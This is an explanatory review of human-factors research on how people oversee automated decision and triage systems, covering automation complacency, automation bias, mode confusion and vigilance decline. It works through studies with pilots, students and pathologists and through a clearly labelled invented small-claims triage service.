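# Automation complacency and mode confusion in the human oversight of automated decision and triage systems

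## What people are asked to do when they oversee an automated system

Human oversight of automation, which engineers call supervisory control, means watching a machine do a task and stepping in when it does the task badly. Pilots oversee autopilots, operators in chemical plants and power stations oversee control computers, and officials now oversee software that sorts benefit applications, scores suspects' risk of reoffending, or drafts letters and rulings. Decades of research and accidents suggest that people fail at this oversight in a few recurring ways. They stop checking a system that usually works (automation complacency), they give its output more weight than the evidence justifies (automation bias), and they lose track of which setting is active (mode confusion).

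*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Much of the research begins by rejecting an inference this definition invites, that the person simply has one thing fewer to do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the premise that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it.

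### The jobs that remain

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of how automation changes the operator's work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She identified two problems that arise when a designer thinks the human operator is unreliable and inefficient and tries to design the operator out of the system. First, designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of operating trouble. Second, the designer still leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate, so the operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support in doing them.

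The operator monitors the automatic system and, when it fails, takes over or calls someone more experienced to do so. Taking over has become harder than the old manual job. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. Physical skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice by the time something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. The operator also lacks a running picture of the plant, and so has to act on minimum information when stepping in suddenly. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

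Monitoring is harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms and compulsory logs don't help much. An alarm can detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. A log makes the operator look at the dials, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The FAA standard includes a warning to designers that users cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively, so they need an active role.

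Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a firm installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The computer decides faster and takes more dimensions into account, so even an attentive operator cannot retrace its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the firm automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what the operator is supposed to judge by. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She thought detailed checking would be possible if the computer used methods and criteria that a person can follow, and worked at a pace they can follow, even where a more efficient method exists. Checking also adds work. She described a study in which performance was worse with computer help than without it, because the operator made the decisions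 anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on other people's studies, including one she knew from a talk, and it describes plants where minutes or seconds could matter. A clerk with a claim form can put the file aside, ask a colleague and come back to it later, and Bainbridge herself thought people impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure. Her points about manual control therefore apply loosely at best to an office that handles cases. Her points about monitoring apply much better, at least where the office bought the software to spend less time on each file, because the clerk then loses the time needed to check well. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed case studies from three fields that depend on technology and found places where the ironies persist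 even though computers have improved.

Today's definitions of oversight keep Bainbridge's two jobs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, and they set out three increasingly demanding ways of achieving that:

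- Handover: the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection: the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- Synergy: the person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either would alone.

Even the least demanding of these assumes that the system can assess its own limits. Systems are often poor at this, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog. For example, when income records conflict with what a welfare applicant declared, the system may register high uncertainty and still carry on, particularly if nobody built a way to pass such cases to an official.

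Human-factors researchers describe people in these positions as "out of the loop". In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley apply the term to people who must decide whether to intervene in a process, detect a critical event, or accept or reject what a computer does. The last description fits an official who sees a recommendation on a screen with buttons to accept or reject it.

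### Stages and levels

What an overseer has to do depends on which parts of the task are automated. Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A weather radar automates only the first stage, so the pilot does the rest, while a car's automatic braking system automates all four.

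Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the degree of automation in the 1970s. At level one, the person gets no help. At levels two to four, the computer offers a full set of options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests a single one. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to object before going ahead. At level seven, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level ten it decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

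The step from level five to level six matters a great deal for an overseer because it reverses what happens to a case if the responsible person does nothing. An official's inattention delays the case at level five but lets the machine's choice go through at level six.

A court or benefits office might use a drafting tool that reads a file and writes a proposed ruling. The tool gathers and analyses the information and, in effect, chooses the outcome, since a draft has to favour one side. A person still acts by signing, so the tool is at about level four, or level five if one click on "approve" also sends the ruling out. An automatic decision system, such as a program that rejects every application received after the deadline and notifies the applicant, covers all four stages at level seven or above.

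A triage system, which is software that sorts incoming cases by urgency, eligibility or route before a person sees them, is harder to place on the scale of automation because the same program can rank low for the cases its overseers see and high for the ones they don't. When it flags a case for human attention, it only analyses the case, and a person decides. Unflagged cases may go down the standard route without anyone having looked at them. For those cases, the software has also decided that no human attention is needed and carried out that decision. People tend to think of triage systems as doing analysis only, which is right just for the flagged cases.

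A system's official label can also understate how automated it is in practice. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. According to the EDPS, they frequently followed the tool's recommendation, and an official who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect made an automated decision. Some authors call this "quasi-automation". Frequent agreement does not prove that it happened in Durham, because officers who thought hard about every suspect would also often agree with a tool that was often right. An observer would need to know what officers did when the tool was wrong.

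Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by Kaber, agree with him that models like this scale may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions differ from real-life observations to a frustrating degree. It seems safest to use the stages and levels to describe who does what, and to be wary of predictions about how well people will perform that are based on the scale.

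### Names for what goes wrong

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually because it has worked well so far. For example, someone compares every electricity bill with the meter for a year, finds no mistakes, and stops reading the bills, so they miss it when the supplier's software later begins to overcharge. Checking less is sensible, rather than complacent, if a system almost never fails and its failures do little harm. Experimenters have reproduced complacency in simulated flight tasks.

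Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than the available evidence justifies. A driver who passes a "no through road" sign because the satnav shows a way through makes a commission error, which means acting on a system's wrong advice. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer sends off a letter with "form" where "from" should be because the spellchecker underlined nothing. Complacency and bias overlap in practice, and either can lead to an omission error. A complacent person doesn't look for contrary evidence, whereas a biased person may look at it and discount it.

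Mode confusion is a different problem, because it can occur even when the machine is working perfectly. A mode is a setting that determines what a system does and how it responds to a given user action. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a person believes is active and the mode that is active, and an action based on that mistaken belief is a mode error. For example, someone who doesn't notice that caps lock is on will type their password in the wrong case. Engineers can describe the mismatch formally by comparing the machine's states with the user's model of them. Bainbridge had already drawn the underlying requirement from earlier work on shared control, which is that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, the same problems arise as in a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

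### An invented small-claims service

A hypothetical online service handles disputes over small sums of money. It receives 10,000 claims a year, and 500 of them need urgent human attention, for example because a legal time limit is about to expire. Staff cannot read every claim on the day it arrives, so a triage system flags the ones that look urgent. It flags 450 of the 500 urgent claims and wrongly flags 475 that are not urgent. All of these numbers are invented.

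| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Unflagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The software finds 90 per cent of the urgent claims and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others, so it sorts 9,475 claims correctly, or just under 95 per cent. A program that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at exactly 95 per cent, because it would be right about all 9,500 non-urgent claims, but it would find no urgent ones. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless as a guide when the cases one is looking for are rare.

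Of the 925 flagged claims, 450 (49 per cent) are really urgent. Of the 9,075 unflagged claims, 50 are, so someone who opened these at random would on average read about 180 for every urgent one.

### Relying too much and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people rely on automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They define use as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk all influence use, but these factors interact and individuals differ so much that use is hard to predict. In one observation that Bainbridge quotes, operators let the computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light and overrode it far more often when loads were heavy, although one might guess that busy people would rely on it more.

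Misuse is overreliance, which can show up as poor monitoring (complacency) or biased decisions (automation bias). Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She connected this with how much people value their own skills. She also thought monitoring eroded those skills, so it is hard to call the operators simply irrational.

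According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because whoever set up the system ignored the base rate, that is, how common the condition is. In the small-claims example, only one claim in twenty is urgent, so the 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to 9,500 claims and the 90 per cent detection rate to only 500. As a result, more than half the flags are wrong. If half of all claims were urgent, the same two rates would make about 95 flags in every 100 correct.

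The same software can push its overseers towards disuse and misuse at once. Staff who find flag after flag mistaken have an understandable reason to take flags less seriously, even though 450 of the flagged people need help now. They have a similar reason to stop checking unflagged claims if they look at a hundred in a row and find nothing, although 50 more people who need help are among the unflagged claims as a whole.

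Someone at the service also chose how urgent a claim must look before the software flags it. A lower threshold would flag some of the 50 but add to the false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, abuse, applies when designers automate functions and managers introduce them without due regard for the effects on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation. This happens when a manager sets the threshold only by how many flags the staff can get through in a day, without asking who will open the other 9,075 claims.

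## How attention and skill fade when a system usually works

In the standard account of automation complacency, a person supervising a system that works well comes to trust it and turns their attention to other tasks. When the system eventually fails, they miss it. Experiments broadly support this account, although the best-known ones suggest that people stop monitoring a system that behaves consistently, even if it isn't especially good.

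### The flight simulation experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well 40 people noticed the failures of an automated monitor in a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks to keep two at the right level, while software monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail on this set-up, which they used in an experiment with 24 people. When the software detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the gauge returned to normal within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

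Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. For one group, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half the group and 9 for the other half. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

The two groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without help, and they did not differ significantly in the first block with the software. In every later block, the changing-reliability group caught significantly more of the failures. After the fourth block it caught over 80 per cent, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The number of failures does not explain the gap, because over the ten blocks with the software, each person in the changing-reliability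 group had 45 failures to catch, and each person in the other group had either 20 or 70, which also averages 45.

Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block did about as badly as people whose software missed two. This fits poorly with the idea that good performance creates trust, because software that misses nearly half of all faults has not performed well. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a view of a device when they first meet it and that the view hardens if the device keeps behaving in the same way. Changing reliability may have kept people from settling on a view of the software. With only 24 people divided among the conditions, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect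 of reliability level.

It is also unclear where the constant group's attention went. They did no better than the other group at steering or managing fuel, which suggests that they didn't move their attention from the gauges to those tasks. But they may have moved it without improving their scores.

Software that catches 87.5 per cent of faults is also much worse than most organisations would buy. The researchers thought complacency could limit performance even with software 99 per cent reliable or better, but they had not tested that. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

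### Competing tasks, long watches and rare targets

People may miss a failure because they have too much else to do, because they have been watching for too long, or because failures are so rare that they no longer expect one. These causes have different remedies, though all three are easily called complacency.

Evidence that competing tasks matter comes from the same simulation. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability was constant. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, software took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time while participants did the other two by hand. When asked afterwards about small oddities in the software's behaviour, participants reported 50 per cent of them if it had been steering, 40 per cent if it had been watching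 the gauges and 25 per cent if it had been managing fuel. They were reporting from memory, so they may have noticed others and forgotten them. But they also got better at steering and at watching the gauges when software did another task, so they evidently used the freed attention. An official who reviews automated decisions between phone calls is in a similar position, and setting aside an hour for reviewing might help more than a reminder to be careful.

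Setting aside a whole day might not help, because vigilance declines with time on a task. Bainbridge based the half-hour limit on Mackworth's experiments, in which people watched for brief, occasional signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the next 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement*. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

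Researchers still disagree about what declines. People might become worse at telling signals from everything else, or more reluctant to report a signal when they are unsure. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while because they daydream or glance away. This is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two. The cause matters to an employer because a rule such as "if in doubt, pass it on" might help a reviewer who has become more reluctant, but not one who has stopped looking.

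Searchers can miss a target because it is rare, even when they have only one task and set their own pace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A case file also stays available until the reviewer moves on. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed the target 7 per cent of the time when it was present in half of the images, and 30 per cent of the time when it was present in only 1 per cent of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

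Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything want more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up each search sooner. On this account, they can still tell a target from a harmless item as well as before. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention instead. If they are right, rare targets and long watches cause errors in much the same way.

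In the invented small-claims service, 49 per cent of flagged claims are urgent, almost the same share as in Wolfe's easy condition. About 0.55 per cent of unflagged claims are urgent, an even smaller share than in his hard condition. If staff read all 9,075 unflagged claims and missed urgent ones at the rate Wolfe found in the hard condition, they would overlook 15 of the 50.

That figure is only an illustration, because reading a claim differs from searching an image and offices give people much less feedback than laboratories do. Caruso and colleagues review experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they received feedback on their answers. When targets are rare, people are mostly told, correctly, that there was nothing there, which may teach them to expect nothing. Staff at the small-claims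 service would seldom hear whether a claim they had passed over was urgent, so they might be less affected. But a reviewer who opens many files and finds nothing is still getting a kind of feedback.

### When checking less is sensible

Section one defined complacency as checking a system less than its failures warrant, so identifying it requires knowing how much checking they warrant. In a passage from 2000 quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety firm Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki argue that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when the real fault may be poor design. An operator with several things to watch has to neglect each of them some of the time, and will therefore miss some failures even with the best possible plan. Showing complacency therefore requires evidence that the operator checked less often than a sensible person would have,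 not just that they missed a failure.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models the best way for an operator to divide their looks among several tasks in a flight simulation, one of which is automated. The best division was the same however reliable the automation was. By this standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient as they saw more of the automation working well. This counts against the complacency explanation, though less against the finding that constant reliability goes with poor monitoring.

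For an office, a simple formula captures the main idea. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the case contains an error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and c is the cost of the check. At the small-claims service, p for an unflagged claim is 50/9,075. Suppose a reviewer who opens an urgent claim recognises it 80 per cent of the time, a missed urgent claim costs the claimant £1,000, and a check takes £5 of staff time. A check then returns about £4.40 on average and isn't worth making. Reading the whole unflagged pile would cost £45,375 and save 40 claimants £1,000 each. If the loss is £5,000, a check returns about £22 and is well worth making. The break-even point is a loss of about £1,134.

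So Moray and Inagaki have a point. With the lower loss, a reviewer who never opens an unflagged claim is acting sensibly by this formula, and calling that reviewer complacent when one of the 50 is found would be unfair.

The formula does not distinguish between who bears the burden of a check and who suffers the loss. The service pays the £5, or the reviewer falls behind with other work, while the claimant loses the £5,000. A reviewer who considered only their own losses would put L near zero and never check anything. For a check to seem worthwhile, they would have to care about the claimant's loss at least 23 per cent as much as if it were their own. Most conscientious people probably do, but a manager can easily pressure them to check less. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Elaine Duffus, a compliance specialist at Wolters Kluwer, says that people with an incentive to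 speed through a process will probably defer to the AI. It may therefore be rational for a reviewer to check less even when that is bad for everyone else.

Aerossurance describes a related distinction by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant. Instead of using the word "complacency", she would ask whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. In terms of the formula, a reviewer who fails to see the risk has underestimated p or L, and better information might change what they do. A reviewer who accepts the risk may already know both values well, particularly if the risk falls on someone else.

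The formula also treats p as known and fixed, although a reviewer can only learn it by checking. A reviewer who recognises 80 per cent of urgent claims and opens 100 unflagged claims at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding no urgent ones. If the software missed 200 urgent claims instead of 50, the same reviewer would still find none about one time in six. A reviewer therefore learns very little from a few checks about whether the system has deteriorated. There is reason to keep opening some claims even when each check loses 60p on average, because an error may lead staff to a fault that affects many other claims.

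The value of d also depends on p. If people overlook rare targets more often, as Wolfe's experiment suggests, a better system makes fewer errors, but those errors are harder to catch. If d is 0.7 instead of 0.8, a check on a £1,000 loss returns £3.86.

Averages also hide the fact that some unflagged claims are much riskier than others, and £5 spent on a claim near its time limit may be worth far more than £5 spent on a random one. The time a check takes also varies widely. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the hypothetical example of an AI system that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them, which might be slower than doing the whole job by hand. Gaube and colleagues note that human overseers can also introduce errors and biases of their own, so a full calculation would subtract the losses from correct decisions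 that reviewers spoil.

### Losing the skill to check

Even a reviewer who has the time and wants to check needs to know what a mistake looks like. Bainbridge expected operators to lose this sort of knowledge if they stopped doing the work themselves. Attention can return as soon as an alarm sounds or a manager walks in, but a faded skill takes practice to recover.

Short periods of automation do not seem to harm later manual performance. In the 1992 experiment in which software took over one task at a time, participants worked by hand for ten minutes, had the software's help for ten, and then returned to manual work, repeating this cycle four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance on the return to manual work, compared with either the participants' own earlier performance or that of a group that had no automation. They left open whether longer periods would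 do harm.

A 2025 study in Poland compared how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI in the months before and after their clinics introduced AI to help find them. The doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of these unaided examinations afterwards. This is worrying because they had no AI to leave the search to in these examinations. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Even if exposure to AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost a habit of looking carefully, which they could perhaps recover quickly, rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma. The result also concerns a visual skill that doctors use at speed, so we can only guess how far it applies to someone who reads claim forms.

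Some experimental evidence suggests that relying on a system can make people worse at detecting malfunctions later. In the gauge-watching experiment, the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, so participants had to catch every malfunction themselves. People whose software's reliability had stayed constant improved, but they did not catch up with those whose software's reliability had varied, although both groups had been equally good at the start. Pressing a key when a pointer drifts takes little skill, so the difference probably came from habit or expectation. If so, switching a system off for a while may not be enough to make people check as well as they would have without it.

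The experiments studied only people who had done the task by hand before the automation arrived. A clerk who joins the small-claims service after it has installed the triage system may never have sorted a day's claims unaided. If staff open only flagged claims, the clerk will also rarely see an urgent claim that the software has missed. The clerk's d might be 0.5 rather than 0.8, which would raise the loss at which a check pays for itself from about £1,134 to about £1,815. The service would then have less reason to ask for checks, and the clerk would get even less practice.

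## How people follow wrong advice and miss what was not flagged

Experimenters have measured how often people miss problems that a system did not flag (omission errors), how often they follow its wrong advice (commission errors), and how often they would have made errors without its help.

### Students and pilots with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. For half of them, the aid announced these events and recommended a response.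 The experimenters told them that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, whereas students without an aid missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

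The aid still improved overall performance, because it was right about the other 88 events:

| | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is the unaided students' total minus their other scores. On these figures, the aid added about 0.13 correct responses each time it was right, and removed 0.38 each time it missed an event and 0.65 each time it gave a wrong instruction. If students had kept behaving the same way, an aid with the same mix of failures would have done more harm than good once it was wrong about 20 per cent of the time, up from 12. This calculation treats all events as equally important, which they rarely are in real life.

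Surprisingly, the students who had the aid underestimated it. They thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. But those who said it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. They answered after the experiment, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than a belief that led them to do it.

Skitka's group then tested ways to reduce these errors with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "verify" beside each instruction or telling students that they must verify everything. Explaining omission and commission errors to students reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. The result for pairs is discouraging for an office that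 hopes to solve the problem with a second signature, although the second student also had multiplication problems to do, and a colleague with no other task might catch more.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using the automated checklist did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional one. In a later study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

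Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making pilots accountable would help, but the accountability they imposed had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, however, were more likely to check the automation against other information and less likely to make errors. It is hard to tell whether feeling accountable made them careful or careful pilots tend to feel accountable. The pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected evidence that had not been there. If case reviewers do the same, an employer can't find out whether they checked a recommendation just by asking them why they agreed with it.

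### Attention as a common cause

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. They argued that people who trust a system too much pay less attention to information that would reveal its mistakes, whether it fails to flag a problem or recommends the wrong action. In support, they noted that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices and persist despite simple practice or instructions.

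In another of Skitka's experiments, seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. Students generally followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka's report concludes that people in the flight simulations probably followed bad advice because they had failed to check the gauges, rather than because they had read and discounted them.

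This is suggestive, but the students were shown the contrary evidence and its exact reliability, and they did not have to fly a plane at the same time. The average also combined two groups, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. Some people may therefore discount contrary evidence even if most don't.

Someone can look at a number that contradicts the recommendation and fail to register it, even though an eye-tracker would show that they had checked. Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give contrary information too little weight or neglect it even after looking at it.

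Automation bias also doesn't require competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people who were doing only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace with a computer's help. This is consistent with an attentional account, because people may put less effort into a task even when they have nothing else to do. The finding also suggests that giving reviewers no other work may not be enough to prevent automation bias.

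### Evidence ignored and evidence discounted

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows a system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person knows about such evidence but follows the system anyway. Evidence is accessible only if someone in that role could reasonably have recognised it as contradictory. If a manager gives a reviewer ten seconds per file, a contradictory letter on page 40 isn't accessible, and the fault lies mainly with the manager.

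Suppose a claimant at the small-claims service attaches a letter showing that her time limit expires on Friday, and the triage system does not flag her claim. A clerk shows weak bias if they put the claim in the ordinary queue without opening the letter, and strong bias if they notice the date in the letter but decide that the software must have taken it into account.

These clerks need different remedies. The clerk who didn't open the letter needs enough time to open it and a reason to care what it says. For weak bias, Jovchevski and colleagues favour holding people accountable before they decide. They cite an experiment by Skitka's group, where students made fewer errors of both kinds when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when held accountable only for their steering. Together with the pilots' results, this suggests that accountability may work, but only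 if it covers what matters and people take it seriously.

Requiring the other clerk to open the letter would not help, because they have already read it. They need to know when to trust their own judgement over the software's, for example because the software reads only the claim form and not the attachments. Jovchevski and colleagues propose design features that keep users from agreeing too easily, by prompting them to reflect or warning them that an output may be unreliable. They think these features might also help with weak bias.

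People may also defer to a tool to protect themselves. According to a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. Neither remedy would do much for someone who already knows the tool's weaknesses and has something to lose by disagreeing with it.

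A person who disagrees with a system can also be sensible to defer to it. Suppose the software is right about 90 per cent of a type of yes-or-no question, the clerk is right about 80 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. The software is right and the clerk wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of cases, while the clerk is right and the software wrong in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent. So when they disagree, the software is right 69 per cent of the time, and a clerk who knew only these figures should accept its answer.

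Knowing that the software doesn't read attachments changes this, because the 90 per cent figure no longer applies to a claim whose crucial fact is in an attachment. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a loan officer knows that an AI's training data under-represents people with irregular incomes but still defers to it about such a person because it has usually been right. The officer is biased because they ignore a specific reason for doubt, not merely because they have less confidence in themselves than in the machine.

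The recent phrase "cognitive surrender" refers to people adopting an AI's answer with hardly any thought of their own. It mostly describes an extreme version of weak bias, since a person who weighs the evidence and then defers to the machine has done some thinking.

### Pathologists with an AI's estimate

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how experts change their judgements when they see an AI's. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first did this alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside them. Each time, they assessed half the images under a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for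 DNA sequencing.

In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, the participant switched from their original side of the threshold to the AI's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38. The researchers therefore report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent (38 of all 560 aided assessments). The rate must have been higher among assessments where the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong, since only those could produce this error.

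The AI nevertheless made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with time pressure it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

Participants abandoned right answers equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 assessments in each condition. The resulting wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and a wide spread in both conditions, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that participants relied more on the AI when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose significantly in statistical terms, from 0.48 to 0.54.

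These middling values suggest that people partly followed the AI's advice. In the researchers' statistical model, the participant's original estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Someone whose own estimate is 20 per cent might settle on 30 after seeing an AI estimate of 40. If the true figure is below 25, a right answer has become wrong even though the person didn't fully accept the advice. Averaging two independent estimates is often a good policy, but it will sometimes have this result.

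Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 cases as examples of strong bias, but it is doubtful that they are.

Two weeks had passed, so participants may not have remembered their first estimates, and some may not have formed an independent view the second time. The researchers also had no group that assessed the images twice without the AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells are known to vary a lot, so some answers would probably have crossed the threshold even without it.

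A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, is closer to a test of strong bias. Participants used another player's record to judge whether that player would cooperate with them, received advice, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent of the control group cooperated, compared with 44 per cent of those told that an AI advised cooperating. The same advice had no significant effect when it was attributed to a human expert. Participants might reasonably have thought that the AI had detected something in the record, but it is less clear why they wouldn't have thought the same of the expert.

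### Distrust and overcorrection

People also reject good advice from machines. Research on algorithm aversion shows that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoid or override it, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues trace this research to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. Algorithm aversion is compatible with high initial trust. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before seeing either at work. People who expect a machine to be nearly perfect may be especially put off by its first obvious mistake, and there is some evidence that a system's failures affect how people use it more than its successes do.

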